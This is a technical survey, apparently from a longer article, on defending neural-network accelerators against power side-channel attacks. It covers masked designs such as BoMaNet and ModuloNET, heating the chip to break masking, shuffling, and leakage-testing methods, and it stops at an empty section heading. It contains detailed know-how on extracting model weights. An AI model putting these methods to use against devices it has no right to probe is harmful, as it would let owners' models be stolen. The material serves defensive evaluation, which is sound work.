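For TVLA, the engineers chose one image as the fixed input and compared it with random images under the same weights. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, the extended journal version, adds that the setup sent fixed and random images in random order. The chip ran at 24 megahertz and the oscilloscope took 125 million samples per second, or about five per clock cycle.

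In a control run with the random-number generator off, t crossed ±4.5 throughout the inference. With the generator on, t stayed within the threshold for up to 2 million traces, except for the crossings during pixel loading described earlier. Recording those traces took a week and filled 28 terabytes, and computing one plot of t took three days on a high-end PC. The engineers estimated that recording 100 million traces, the number used in some AES evaluations, would take about a year.

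The control run shows that the equipment could detect first-order leakage from this circuit. With 2 million traces split evenly, the test could detect a difference in means of less than 1 percent of the noise.

However, a trace this long should produce roughly one hundred false alarms, dozens of them outside the first layer, yet *BoMaNet* reports none there and gives no reason. Averaging neighbouring samples before the test would explain their absence, but it could also blur a very brief leak such as a glitch.

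A second-order t-test on the whole network also found no leakage with 1 million traces. A secret split into two shares normally has second-order leakage, so this result reflects the noise more than the security of the design. To check their method, the engineers tested the AND gate on its own, with a slower clock and 333 samples per cycle. A single gate's signal was too faint to show leakage even with 10 million traces. With 32 copies of the gate running on the same data, 500,000 traces showed clear second-order leakage and no first-order leakage. This is good evidence that the gate itself is first-order secure, but the test doesn't cover the connections between gates in a complete network, where shares can meet.

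The passing result covers only first-order power leakage from one small digit classifier on one board. Users' inputs, the architecture and fault-injection attacks were out of scope. The engineers also left the weights unmasked and relied on fresh random bits to hide the results computed from them. Dubey and Aysu acknowledge in a 2023 overview of the group's work, *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware*, that the unmasked weights in a later design are a problem for template attacks, in which the attacker first studies an identical chip. A test that uses the same weights in both groups cannot detect leakage from the unmasked weights.

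### Shuffling and a cheaper gate

The 2021 journal version first introduces a faster adder, which combines groups of digits in parallel instead of passing the carry from one digit to the next. It finishes in about 31 cycles instead of 100, so the chip needs to keep only 32 running totals and the overhead in lookup tables falls from 5.4 times to 4.7 times.

The engineers then added shuffling to make second-order attacks harder. Before each layer, the chip picks a random starting neuron, computes from there to the last one, and then goes back to the first neuron to compute the rest. This adds only 16 lookup tables and 10 one-bit registers, because the hardware just starts reading the weights at a different address.

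They estimate that shuffling 1,024 neurons multiplies the number of traces an attack needs by 1,024², or about a million, because a given neuron is computed at a given moment in only one trace out of 1,024. This divides the correlation by 1,024, and the number of traces grows with the square of that factor. But an attacker can add up the power at all 1,024 possible moments. The sum always includes the target neuron, along with the noise of the other moments, so the correlation is divided by only about 32 and the number of traces grows by a factor of about a thousand. The shuffle also only rotates the order, which is less random than a full shuffle. Neuron 5 still follows neuron 4 in all but one of the 1,024 rotations, so an attacker who finds the starting point knows the whole order.

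The introduction claims second-order security up to at least 3 million traces, but the tests reported for the shuffled design are first-order. They cover the whole output layer and the transition from the input layer to the first hidden layer, using traces recorded at the slower clock speed. Shuffling lowered t during the input layer but did not bring it under the threshold. The engineers also converted the traces into frequency spectra, because a shift in time changes a spectrum much less than it changes the trace. With 2 million traces, t stayed below 4.5 in the spectra as well.

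They also tried a smaller AND gate that fits into one lookup table and has no internal registers. It cut the area of the whole design to roughly a third. However, glitches inside the table made an adder built from these gates leak after about 270,000 traces, so a laboratory that stopped at 200,000 would have passed it.

*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* nevertheless argues that such a gate may be good enough. Attackers can already extract similar networks by sending a few million chosen inputs and analysing the outputs, so the paper argues that a side-channel defence need not withstand more traces than that. This is a sensible way to set a target, because stronger protection against power analysis gains little if an easier attack remains possible. But the query attack needs the outputs, so a device that acts on its result without revealing it would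 block that attack and still be open to power analysis, which needs only known inputs. The 270,000 traces used to detect a leak are also well short of a few million, although detecting a leak with that many traces does not mean that an attacker could extract the weights with them.

### A coprocessor that runs different networks

The circuits described so far each run one fixed network. In *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues built a masked coprocessor that a small processor controls through five instructions added to RISC-V, an open instruction set. A programmer writes the network in C and can switch masking on or off for each layer, for example to save time on layers whose weights are public.

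The design returns to arithmetic masking and computes every sum modulo a power of two, as the group's 2022 design ModuloNET did. This removes MaskedNet's sign problem. The remaining non-linear steps use domain-oriented masking, a way of building AND gates that is proven to be first-order secure even when glitches occur.

Masking doubles the running time, from 4,997 cycles to 10,150 for the test network, which has 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs. Part of the difference arises because the two circuits that process one share each in masked mode can split the work between them in unmasked mode. The coprocessor is much faster than masked software. For a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, the paper estimates 467,000 cycles, against about 20 million for a masked program on a microcontroller.

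The t-test used 1 million traces in each group and covered four configurations: masking on everywhere, off everywhere, off only in the second hidden layer, and off only in the output layer. Apart from the input layer, t crossed 4.5 only where masking was off. Turning masking off in a single layer is a stronger control than the one for BoMaNet, because the same set of traces then includes layers with and without detected leakage. CPA succeeded after 6,000 traces with masking off and failed with 1 million with masking on.

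The input layer crossed the threshold again. Dubey and colleagues again attribute this to the loading of pixels, but this time they also ran a version that prepares the shares in advance instead of during the computation. They report that this confirmed their explanation, but they don't show the plot.

They also write that if TVLA detects no leakage in a design, CPA has none to exploit. This holds at most for attacks of the same order that use no more traces than the TVLA test did. MaskedNet, for example, resisted first-order attacks but not a second-order one.

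| Design | Area, compared with unmasked | Cycles, compared with unmasked | Test with masking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | 2.3 times | 2.3 times | First-order CPA fails with 100,000 traces, second-order succeeds with 3,700 |
| BoMaNet | 5.9 times | 1.03 times | First-order t-test, up to 2 million traces |
| BoMaNet with faster adder and shuffling | 5.5 times | 1.03 times | First-order t-tests on parts of the inference |
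| RISC-V coprocessor | Not reported | 2 times | First-order t-test, 1 million traces per group |

### Larger numbers and finished chips

Commercial networks rarely use one-bit weights. Dubey and colleagues describe how to extend their coprocessor to 8-bit weights but do not report measurements of that version. Multiplying each share by a weight stays simple. Most of the extra masked logic is needed for ReLU, which must combine every bit of the result with the masked sign, and for pooling layers, which must compare masked values to find the largest.

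Other engineers have masked an accelerator that uses fixed-point arithmetic, where every value has a set number of binary places. They had to modify the usual arithmetic masking, which could otherwise produce incorrect results. *Double Strike* (2026) cites this accelerator but attacks a different defence, based on approximate computation.

*A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* applies masking to a custom 28-nanometre chip, protecting both weights and inputs. In a threshold implementation, no part of the circuit receives all the shares of a value, so a glitch cannot recombine them. The chip occupies 0.159 square millimetres and runs at 125 megahertz. Its protection adds 64 percent to the area and multiplies the energy by 5.5. The area figure is not directly comparable with BoMaNet's 5.9 times, which leaves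 out memory blocks. Including them would lower BoMaNet's ratio, because they did not grow. For a battery-powered sensor, the extra energy is likely to be a bigger problem than the extra area.

Dubey and Aysu had their coprocessor made as a 130-nanometre chip in 2023. They received the chips shortly before submitting their overview, so the leakage results in the overview come from the FPGA version.

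## ModuloNET: a masked network that leaked when the chip was heated

MaskedNet and BoMaNet kept the network's arithmetic and adapted the masking to it. MaskedNet's sign bit still leaked, and BoMaNet's full masking required 5.9 times the area. *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) changed the network instead. Arithmetic masking works well in ciphers because their numbers wrap around at a fixed limit. Unlike a published cipher standard, a network can be changed to make masking easier, because its owner can retrain it.

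### Sums that wrap around

ModuloNET computes every sum modulo a fixed number K, so a result that reaches K starts again from zero. Numbers in the upper half of the range stand for negative ones. Here is a neuron with two inputs and K = 16:

```
pixels 5 and 3, weights +1 and −1, so the true sum is 2

shares of 5:      12 and 9     (21 wraps to 5)
shares of 3:      7 and 12     (19 wraps to 3)

first circuit:    12 − 7  = 5
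second circuit:   9 − 12  = −3, which wraps to 13
both together:    5 + 13  = 18, which wraps to 2
```

Neither circuit handles a pixel or the true sum. Each share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15, even after a weight of −1 changes its sign. The top bit of a share is therefore set in half of the runs whatever the weight, which removes MaskedNet's sign leak.

The adders still produce carries, but each carry depends on only one share of each value, so ordinary adders are enough. Dubey and colleagues estimate that a 15-bit adder built from BoMaNet's masked gates takes 716 lookup tables, while a second ordinary adder takes 5 to 10.

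The activation function uses the sign of the sum, which depends on both shares. If the weights in the example were −1 and +1, the true sum would be −2, which wraps to 14. In binary, 14 is 1110 and 2 is 0010, so the top bit gives the sign. As in MaskedNet, the chip computes this bit from masked carries, but it uses domain-oriented masking. A converter then turns the resulting Boolean shares back into arithmetic shares.

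The output layer also has to change, because a score of −2, stored as 14, would rank above a score of 5. The chip therefore picks the highest score below K/2, and chooses among the others only if no score is below K/2.

K has to be large enough for the true sums to fit. With K = 8,192, the network misclassified 35.86 percent of handwritten digits in the test set. The error fell to 1.5 percent with K = 16,384 and to 1.23 percent with K = 32,768, the value the designers chose. Accuracy was lower than that of ordinary binarised networks by 0.27 percentage points on the digits and by 0.77 points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

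ModuloNET uses 34.2 percent fewer flip-flops (one-bit registers) and 42.6 percent fewer lookup tables than BoMaNet, and takes about the same time. Its combined count of flip-flops and lookup tables is 3.6 times that of an unmasked version. It needs 96 fresh random bits per clock cycle, compared with 73 for BoMaNet.

### The proof and the first test

Dubey and colleagues support the design with proofs as well as measurements. In the basic probing model, the attacker can read the value on any one wire of the circuit, and the circuit is first-order secure if no wire's value depends on a secret. In the glitch-extended probing model, a probe on a wire also reveals every signal that feeds into it, back to the last register, because a glitch could briefly expose any combination of those signals.

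If a wire carries a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ r, where r is a fresh random bit, an ordinary probe reads only a random-looking bit. A glitch-extended probe reads b₀ and b₁ separately, which together give the secret b. Domain-oriented masking avoids this by storing a₀b₁ ⊕ r in a register before adding a₀b₀, so a probe on the final wire reads the stored bit but not b₁ itself.

The paper proves that the weighted sum, the activation function and most of the output layer are secure in the glitch-extended model. For the converters between Boolean and arithmetic shares, it proves security only in the basic model. The proofs assume that the attacker cannot probe the circuit that creates the first shares.

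The engineers then ran TVLA on an FPGA clocked at 1.5 megahertz. A full inference would have taken 1.9 seconds at that speed, so they cut each hidden layer from 1,024 neurons to 64. They tested the input layer in a version that prepares its shares in advance. With 1 million traces per group, |t| stayed below 4.5 for each component alone and for the whole network. A short, randomly chosen part of the inference also passed with 10 million traces. The same circuits failed when the engineers turned off the random numbers.

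Dubey and colleagues acknowledged that first-order secure circuits on FPGAs can start to leak at high temperature, voltage or clock frequency, but left this problem to later work.

### A second team rebuilds the design

In *Bake It Till You Make It*, Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues (2024) studied how heat affects ModuloNET's leakage. ModuloNET's code was not public, so they rebuilt the circuit on a different FPGA from the description in the ModuloNET paper. Their network had 100 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and ten outputs.

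The first version showed leakage at room temperature after only 100,000 traces. The verification tool VERICA traced the problem to the converter from Boolean to arithmetic shares, which passed the check in the basic probing model but failed it in the glitch-extended model. The circuit stored one-bit shares in memory and padded them with random bits after reading them back. Padding them before storage solved the problem.

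This was one of the components that the original proofs covered only in the basic model. Mehta and colleagues suspect that the original circuit did not have the flaw, because it passed its t-test. But a team that trusted the published description and skipped its own measurements would have built a leaking chip. The repaired version passed with 2 million traces, 1 million in each group.

### Heating the chip through its inputs

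ModuloNET stores the user's image in the FPGA's block memories, which are small units of storage spread across the chip. Changing a stored bit takes energy, which becomes heat. An attacker can therefore heat the chip without changing its circuit by repeatedly sending images of alternating zeros and ones, which make the memory flip many bits at every write.

The researchers imitated this attack in an experiment. A t-test needs fixed and random images in the input memory, so they could not flip that memory at the same time. Instead, they added 120 half-size memory blocks and rewrote each one in every clock cycle while the network ran, or ten million times per second at the design's clock speed of 10 megahertz. A real user would have to load images that fast, which many products would not allow. A camera, for example, might deliver only 30 frames per second.

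The test board had no temperature sensor, so the researchers measured the die temperature (the temperature of the silicon) on a second board. It peaked at 42.1 °C with normal images and at 72.9 °C with flipping images, levelling off after about 20 minutes. Both are within the FPGA's permitted range.

With the heater on, t-values from 2 million traces crossed ±4.5 at some points in the hidden and output layers. Mehta and colleagues plot the t-values but do not give the peak in the text. At one sample per clock cycle, a trace has about 10,400 samples. Testing that many samples would produce only 0.07 false alarms on average, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

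They also attacked the weights with CPA, predicting the Hamming distance in the registers. They then repeated the first-order attack with the heater off and the board in a climate chamber at 61.5 °C, which corresponds to a die temperature of 70 °C according to a power-estimation tool. The table gives the approximate number of traces at which each attack succeeded.

| Conditions | Attack | Hidden layer | Output layer |
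|---|---|---|---|
| Masking off, no heating | First-order | 230,000 | 70,000 |
| Masking on, no heating | First-order | Fails with 1 million | Fails with 500,000 |
| Masking on, no heating | Second-order | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Masking on, heated by memory | First-order | 880,000 | 200,000 |
| Masking on, climate chamber | First-order | 70,000 | 110,000 |

Heating clearly broke the first-order protection, but the memory heater did not reduce the number of traces needed to steal the weights. A second-order attack on the unheated chip worked with 200,000 traces, as many as the attack on the heated output layer required and far fewer than the attack on the heated hidden layer. Only heating in the climate chamber allowed an attack with fewer than 200,000 traces.

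I would not read much into the exact trace counts. The attack on the masked hidden layer in the chamber succeeded after 70,000 traces, while the attack on the unmasked one at room temperature took 230,000, and masking theory does not explain why the protected circuit would be easier to attack. The attacks also compared the correct guess with 14 wrong ones at selected points and did not extract a whole model.

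### Why heat can undo masking

Masking assumes that each share contributes to the power draw independently. De Cnudde, Ender and Moradi (2018) argue in *Hardware Masking, Revisited* that real chips violate this assumption, and show that published secure designs leak under certain conditions. The circuits that process the two shares draw current from the same supply, so activity in one can affect how much the other draws, an effect called coupling.

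A simple model shows the effect. Split a secret bit into shares x₁ and x₂, and let the power be

$$P = x_1 + x_2 + c\,x_1x_2$$

where c is the strength of the coupling. If the secret is 0, the shares are both 0 or both 1, and the average power is 1 + c/2. If the secret is 1, exactly one share is 1, and the average is 1. Without coupling, the averages are equal. With it, they differ by c/2, and the chip has first-order leakage even though no wire ever carries the secret. The glitch-extended model tracks signals along wires and through gates, so a proof in that model does not exclude this leak.

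Temperature changes how fast transistors switch. Heat speeds them up by lowering the voltage at which they turn on, but it also slows them down by making charge move less easily through them. As the surrounding air went from 25 to 61.5 °C, the researchers measured a drop in a flip-flop's delay from 793 to 783 picoseconds, and in the delay across a chain of ten inverters from 85 to 77 picoseconds. At 73.6 °C, both delays were longer than at 25 °C, at 807 and 109 picoseconds. These shifts change when glitches occur and how the activity of the two shares overlaps.

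The chamber experiment is evidence that heat caused the leak. The memory heater also loads the power supply, which might by itself have strengthened the coupling, but the chip leaked in the chamber with the heater off. It is less clear how the small changes in delay produce a leak of this size, and Mehta and colleagues leave the theory to future work.

Heat may also have amplified a leak that was already there. In the simple model, doubling c doubles the difference in means, so a quarter of the traces is enough to detect it. The unheated chip passed with 1 million traces per group, but a difference smaller than about 0.6 percent of the noise could have gone undetected.

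Heat can also hinder an attack. In *Temperature Impact on Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks on Shared FPGAs*, Glamočanin and colleagues (2023) measured power with sensors built into the FPGA, as an attacker without physical access would. They found that CPA succeeded less often as the air grew warmer. The sensors were sensitive to temperature. Mehta and colleagues suggest a different kind of sensor for remote attacks.

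They found no easy countermeasure. Keeping the images in a separate memory chip would move the heat elsewhere but slow the accelerator. Dividing the block memory more efficiently would save power, though nobody has checked how this affects a masked design. Storing the images in flip-flops made things worse, with a die temperature of 83.9 °C. Limiting how often the user can write new inputs looks more promising to me, at least for products that need only a few inferences per second, but it would not stop an attacker who heats the chip from outside.

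### What a test plan should fix

TVLA requires the two groups of traces to be mixed at random. This keeps the comparison fair only at the chip's temperature during the test, so a chip that passes when cool can still leak when hot.

The plan should therefore specify the die temperature. The room's temperature is a poor substitute, since the same design ran 31 degrees hotter when its memory was busy. The tester should let the chip reach a steady temperature before recording, and include one run near the top of the chip's permitted temperature range.

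In a talk on their paper, Ender, Moradi and De Cnudde (2018) list other conditions that they varied. These include supply voltage, clock frequency, circuit size, the distance between the shares, and the shunt resistor, a small resistor in the supply line used to measure current. The two tests of ModuloNET differed in several of these conditions. The first used a 1.5-megahertz clock and a 1-ohm shunt, and the second used a 10-megahertz clock and no shunt. A test plan should specify all of these conditions and include the product's real clock speed among the values tested.

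The distance between shares depends on placement and routing, the step in which software decides where each part of the circuit sits on the FPGA. *Coupling Leakage in Theory and Practice* (Müller, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) addresses flaws that appear at this stage in masked designs. Recompiling a design can move the shares closer together even if the code hasn't changed, so the test report should identify the exact compiled version.

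The test plan for a neural network should also define the workload by stating how quickly inputs arrive, what they contain and which other parts of the chip are active. One run should load images with alternating patterns as fast as the product's interface allows.

Smart-card makers have long assumed that an attacker can control voltage and temperature. A contact card takes its power and usually its clock from the terminal, which the attacker may have built. Card chips therefore typically contain sensors that stop or reset the chip when voltage, frequency or temperature leaves the permitted range. These sensors mainly guard against faults, and a temperature sensor set to the permitted range would not have stopped this attack, because the FPGA never left that range. A card's user also has little opportunity to heat it through its inputs, since it receives mostly short commands over a slow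 connection, whereas the user of an inference engine may be able to send large images continuously.

Testing every combination of temperature and voltage would take a long time. Three temperatures and three voltages make nine sets of traces, and a single set for BoMaNet took a week to record. A tester could first look for the worst combination using short parts of the inference, then record a full set only at that combination. The short parts should come from several layers, because the memory heater exposed the output layer much more than the hidden layer, while the climate chamber affected both about equally.

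## A shuffled network on which two leakage tests disagree

Masking is meant to remove the difference in means that TVLA tests for. Shuffling only spreads that difference over time, so a shuffled chip may pass simply because the tester recorded too few traces. In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou propose comparing the whole distribution of power at each time sample instead of its mean. They ran both tests on a shuffled network, and only the new one clearly detected leakage.

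### How the chip draws a random order

Software usually shuffles with the Fisher-Yates algorithm, which works through the list of multiplications from the last place to the first. At place i, counting from 0, it draws a random number r, divides it by i + 1, and swaps the entry at i with the entry whose place is the remainder.

The division can reveal the shuffled order, because an attacker who reads the remainders from the power trace can undo the swaps. *BlackJack* (2023) traces the leakage to this step and moves the shuffling into hardware, which isn't an option for someone programming a finished microcontroller.

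*Make Shuffling Great Again* keeps the shuffling in software and disguises r before dividing it. Suppose r is 12 and the divisor is 7, so the remainder should be 5. The chip multiplies 12 by a secret number, say 3, and adds a random multiple of 7, say 28. Dividing the result, 64, by 7 leaves 1. The chip then multiplies that remainder by 5, which reverses the multiplication by 3 because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves 1 when divided by 7. This last step uses only shifts, additions and subtractions. An attacker watching the division sees 64 and 1 but not the 5 that determines the swap.

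The secret multipliers stay the same from run to run, and an attacker doesn't have to guess them all together. The first swap alone decides which multiplication comes last, and it depends on only one multiplier. For 784 inputs, that multiplier has 336 possible values modulo 784, and the attacker could test each one against the end of the trace. The designers consider the possible combinations of multipliers, about 2⁴⁵ for 20 inputs, too many to try, but someone who can read the remainders may be able to find the order with far fewer guesses.

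The designers tested the scheme with CPA on a network with seven inputs. A few hundred traces were enough to recover a weight from the unprotected version. On the shuffled version, 50,000 traces revealed only the weight's sign, probably because most of the other numbers in that part of the trace were positive. Shuffling added 4 to 10 percent to the running time, which is little compared with masking, but the experiment rules out only one kind of attack.

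### Why the difference in means shrinks

The network in *Beyond TVLA* has 784 inputs, and only the first input differs between the two groups of traces. Without shuffling, the chip multiplies that input by its weight at the same moment in every run. Call the resulting difference between the group means Δ. With shuffling, this multiplication falls at a given moment in only one run out of 784, and in the other runs the chip is handling products that are the same in both groups:

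$$\frac{1}{784}\,\Delta + \frac{783}{784}\cdot 0 = \frac{\Delta}{784}$$

As with the shuffled version of BoMaNet, the number of traces needed grows with the square of this factor. The square here is about 615,000, and the actual increase is larger because the changing order also adds noise. Standard TVLA cannot recover the loss by adding up the power at all possible positions, because it tests each time sample separately.

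This dilution also affects comparisons of whole distributions. At any moment, 99.87 percent of the traces in each group contain some other product, so the two distributions are nearly identical no matter how distinctive the target product is.

### The Anderson-Darling statistic

Anderson-Darling leakage assessment (ADLA), as the researchers call their test, uses only the order of the measured values. At each time sample, the tester pools the n values from each group and sorts all 2n from lowest to highest. Among the lowest i values, M of them come from group A. If both groups have the same distribution, M should be close to half of i all the way up the list. The statistic adds up the squared deviations:

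$$A^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{2n-1} \frac{(2M_i - i)^2}{i\,(2n-i)}$$

The denominator is smallest at both ends of the list, which gives extra weight to differences among very low and very high values.

Suppose group A contains 4, 5, 6 and 7, and group B contains 1, 2, 9 and 10. Both means are 5.5, so t is 0. Sorted by value, the groups are B B A A A A B B, and A² is 1.09, close to the average of 1 for two identical distributions. But with 50 values per group in the same pattern, A² would be about 12.5, while t would still be 0.

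Mikulec and colleagues wanted ADLA to raise false alarms as rarely as TVLA, at a rate of 6.8 in a million at each time sample. The distribution of A² for large groups without leakage has no simple formula, so they calculated its first four moments, fitted a standard curve to them and obtained a threshold of 11.18. The first version of the paper, dated March 2026, gave 11.99 because it used a rate of 3.4 in a million, which covers only one side of TVLA's ±4.5 threshold.

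A fitted curve is not very accurate this far out in the tail. When A² is large, the chance of exceeding it is close to √3 times the chance that a standard normal variable falls outside ±√(2A²). At A² = 11.18, this gives about 4 in a million, so ADLA is slightly stricter than intended.

ADLA is only slightly less sensitive than TVLA when only the means differ. With normally distributed noise, A² averages about 1 + 0.48t², so a t of 4.5 corresponds to an A² of 10.7. Because A² grows with the square of t, it exceeds its threshold by a larger factor. A t of 9 is twice the TVLA threshold, while the corresponding A² of 40 is 3.6 times the ADLA threshold. These larger margins come partly from the squaring, although the first version of the paper treated them as a sign of greater sensitivity.

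### What the two tests found

The current version of the paper tests the first hidden neuron of an image classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and ten outputs. The network runs on a Cortex-M4, a common 32-bit processor core for microcontrollers. The researchers recorded 25,000 traces per group, analysed 108,300 time samples and repeated the comparison in four settings. TVLA stayed near its threshold, but in the setting they show in detail, A² crossed 11.18 at three time samples.

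These results are weaker evidence than they may seem, because 0.74 false alarms are expected in a trace this long. The highest |t| on a chip with no leakage would typically be about 4.5, so noise alone would typically produce a TVLA result near the threshold.

Three crossings are harder to explain by chance. If samples were independent, a chip with no leakage would produce three or more about 4 percent of the time, or 1 percent at the stricter rate of 4 in a million. But neighbouring samples are correlated, so one chance fluctuation can cause several crossings, and testing four settings gives four chances for this to happen. A second set of traces, as in the standard TVLA procedure, would help to determine whether the crossings are due to leakage.

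If the leak is real, it probably doesn't come from the shuffled multiplication itself. With 25,000 traces per group, a product that appears in one in 784 runs can raise the average A² by only about 0.3, even if its two possible values look completely different in the trace. In this best case, the tester would need roughly 800,000 traces per group to reach the threshold.

The result in the first version is more doubtful for the same reason. That version tested a different network, with random delays as well as shuffling, and reported that ADLA crossed its threshold at two samples with 850 traces per group. At any given moment, the target product would have appeared in about one trace per group.

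A more likely source is the neuron's finished sum. The chip can add the products in any order, but it always reaches the same total, apart from small rounding differences, at about the same time. If the recording covers only the neuron's 784 multiplications, its 108,300 samples allow about 138 for each multiplication and addition. One of the two time samples that the researchers later chose for an attack is number 108,106, 194 samples before the end. Fewer than two multiplications would remain at that point, and the running total would already include the target product in almost every run.

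This could also explain why the two tests disagree. The one or two products still missing from the total vary from run to run, so the power at that moment takes many different values. Changing the first input could alter the spread of those values while leaving their mean almost unchanged. All this is inferred from the timing, and the paper does not test it.

Shuffling would not protect against such a leak. If an attacker could set the other 783 inputs to zero, the finished sum would equal the target product plus the bias, whatever the order. *Make Shuffling Great Again* mentions an earlier shuffled design that defends against zero inputs because they would make an attack much easier.

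### From three crossings to one byte

The researchers followed up with an attack using 50,000 traces. It recovered the exponent byte of one weight.

The network stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The exponent gives the size of the weight to within a factor of two. Every weight from 1 up to but not including 2, such as 1.43, has a stored exponent of 127. An attacker who knows only the exponent still doesn't know the sign or the exact value. The first layer alone has 235,200 weights, and the experiment covered one of them on one board.

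The attack assumes that the attacker can vary one input while holding the others constant. The owner of a smart camera could do this only by feeding images directly into the chip. The attacker also has to know where in the trace to look. The attack multiplied the signal at sample 108,106 by the signal at sample 85, and the trace contains 5.9 billion pairs of samples. Searching even a small fraction of them would turn up many strong correlations by chance.

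Multiplying two samples suggests a second-order attack, but the researchers multiplied the raw values. The usual method, which Moradi, Richter and colleagues, in *Leakage Detection with the χ2-Test* (2018), describe, subtracts each sample's mean first. Write the two signals as their means m₁ and m₂ plus the deviations u and v:

$$(m_1 + u)(m_2 + v) = m_1m_2 + m_2u + m_1v + uv$$

Only the last term combines information from both samples. If m₂ is not zero, the term m₂u includes any first-order leakage in the first sample, so the attack could have worked because sample 108,106 leaks on its own. Sample 85 falls within the first multiplication, which involves the target weight in only one run out of 784, so it probably contributes little. Repeating the attack with the means subtracted, and then with sample 108,106 alone, would show whether sample 85 contributes to the attack.

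A correct exponent could also be a lucky guess. In *Make Shuffling Great Again*, the candidate weights ranged from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.01 and had only ten different exponents. If the new attack used a similar range, a randomly chosen exponent would be right about one time in ten. Recovering the exponents of twenty or thirty weights in the same way would be much stronger evidence.

### The chi-squared test and its bins

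Moradi and colleagues had already proposed a different way to compare whole distributions, Pearson's chi-squared (χ²) test. The tester makes a histogram of each group's measured values at one time sample, using the same bins for both, and compares the counts with those expected if the groups had the same distribution. In their worked example, one group has 120 measurements and the other has 100:

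| | Bin 0 | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 24 | 59 | 28 | 9 |
| Second group | 23 | 57 | 20 | 0 |

For each cell, the tester squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides the result by the expected count. These values add up to 8.64, and a total at least this large would arise by chance 3.5 percent of the time. Merging the last two bins of the same measurements lowers the total to 3.34 and raises the probability to 19 percent.

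Mikulec and colleagues found that the result of the χ² test on their own traces depended heavily on the number of bins and where the boundaries lay. Moradi and colleagues suggest using one bin for each value the oscilloscope can output and leaving out empty bins, which at least fixes the choice in advance. Otherwise, a tester could make a borderline chip pass or fail by trying several sets of bins and reporting only one. ADLA does not need bins because it uses only the order of the values.

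### Training a classifier to find the leak

Moos, Wegener and Moradi, in *DL-LA* (2021), replace the fixed statistic with a neural network. In deep-learning leakage assessment (DL-LA), the evaluator trains the network on labelled traces of the chip processing one of two fixed inputs, then uses it to classify new traces. If the traces contain no usable difference, the network will be right about half the time. The evaluator reports leakage if random guessing would have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing as well or better.

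When the leak is faint, this test needs many new traces, called the validation set. A classifier that is right 60 percent of the time needs 470 of them to pass, and one that is right 51 percent of the time needs 45,600. Moos and colleagues count only the training traces as the number needed to find the leak, because the validation set just confirms that the classifier works, but the laboratory still has to record both sets.

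They compared the three methods on implementations of PRESENT, a small cipher for devices with limited resources. The table gives the number of traces each method needed, with the t-test at its best-performing order.

| Implementation | t-test | χ² test | DL-LA, training | DL-LA, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked, random clock | 2,000 | 4,900 | 150 | 10,000 |
| Masked, on an FPGA | 1,100,000 | 600,000 | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
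| Masked, on a custom chip | 8,100,000 | 15,000,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Masked, shares processed in turn, misaligned traces | Fails with 50 million | Fails with 50 million | 25,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

The χ² test outperformed the t-test on the masked FPGA but not on the custom chip, so neither can safely replace the other. DL-LA did best where the leak's timing varied or the leak was spread over several samples. In the last row, the researchers applied the t-test to the best combination of time samples from an aligned version of the experiment, and it still detected no leakage.

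DL-LA also produces one result for the whole trace, which avoids the false alarms that come from testing every sample separately. In another experiment by Moos and colleagues, a masked program on a microcontroller produced traces of 200,000 samples, nearly twice as long as those of the shuffled neuron. The t-test and χ² test statistics repeatedly crossed their thresholds. The researchers believe that no single sample leaked and attribute the crossings to the length of the traces.

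A classifier's failure to learn is weak evidence that a chip is secure, since a different network or longer training might succeed. Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same traces can give different results. DL-LA is also slower than the t-test. For the masked FPGA, the t-test took about a minute and a half on 10 million traces, while DL-LA took 51 minutes on 4.5 million, even with a graphics processor.

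Moos and colleagues used the PRESENT cipher in all nine of their case studies. On a neural network, DL-LA would share TVLA's problem with input loading, because the classifier could succeed just by recognising how the chip loads the two inputs. They can estimate which time samples influenced the classifier most, but they warn that this may miss some of the leaking points. For the shuffled neuron, a tester could train one classifier on the multiplications alone and another on the last few hundred samples. If only the second classifier worked, the finished sum would be the likely source of the leak.

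## ISO/IEC 17825 and FIPS 140-3: the pass-or-fail standard for cryptographic modules

The same chip can pass or fail depending on whether it is assessed with the t-test, the Anderson-Darling test or a trained classifier, so a certification programme needs one rule that every laboratory applies in the same way. ISO/IEC 17825 provides such a rule for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software units that hold keys and encrypt or sign data. The current edition, *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (ISO/IEC, 2024), replaced the first edition (2016). The standard applies to modules at security levels 3 and 4, the two highest levels in the companion standard ISO/IEC 19790.

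### What the laboratory does

The laboratory sends commands to the module through its ordinary interface and measures its power draw, electromagnetic emission and running time, without using details of the circuit. It looks for leakage of critical security parameters (CSPs). The standard's examples are cryptographic keys and authentication data, such as passwords, PINs and biometric data.

The tests take three forms. Timing analysis checks whether the running time depends on a secret. In simple analysis, the tester inspects traces, mostly by eye, for patterns that reveal which instructions ran. Differential analysis applies statistics to many traces.

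*WiP*, a 2022 paper by Saarinen on applying the standard to newer ciphers, outlines the general statistical test, a form of TVLA in which the two groups of traces differ in the CSP. The module fails if |t| crosses the threshold at any time sample. Under the 2016 edition, Level 3 required 10,000 traces and Level 4 required 100,000, both with the usual threshold of 4.5. In the final draft of the second edition (2023), the pass-or-fail annex also includes a time limit for each level.

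Only first-order tests are required. MaskedNet would probably have passed a Level 3 test, because detecting the leak in its sign bit took about 40,000 traces. However, a second-order attack succeeded with about 3,700 traces.

The 2024 edition updates the test methods, numbers its requirements and adds an introduction on how much confidence a pass justifies. There, ISO/IEC describes that confidence as "low to medium" and rules out a high level because the testing is closed-box. It also warns that attackers with more resources may succeed with the same kinds of attack that a module withstood in the laboratory.

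### Calibrating the equipment

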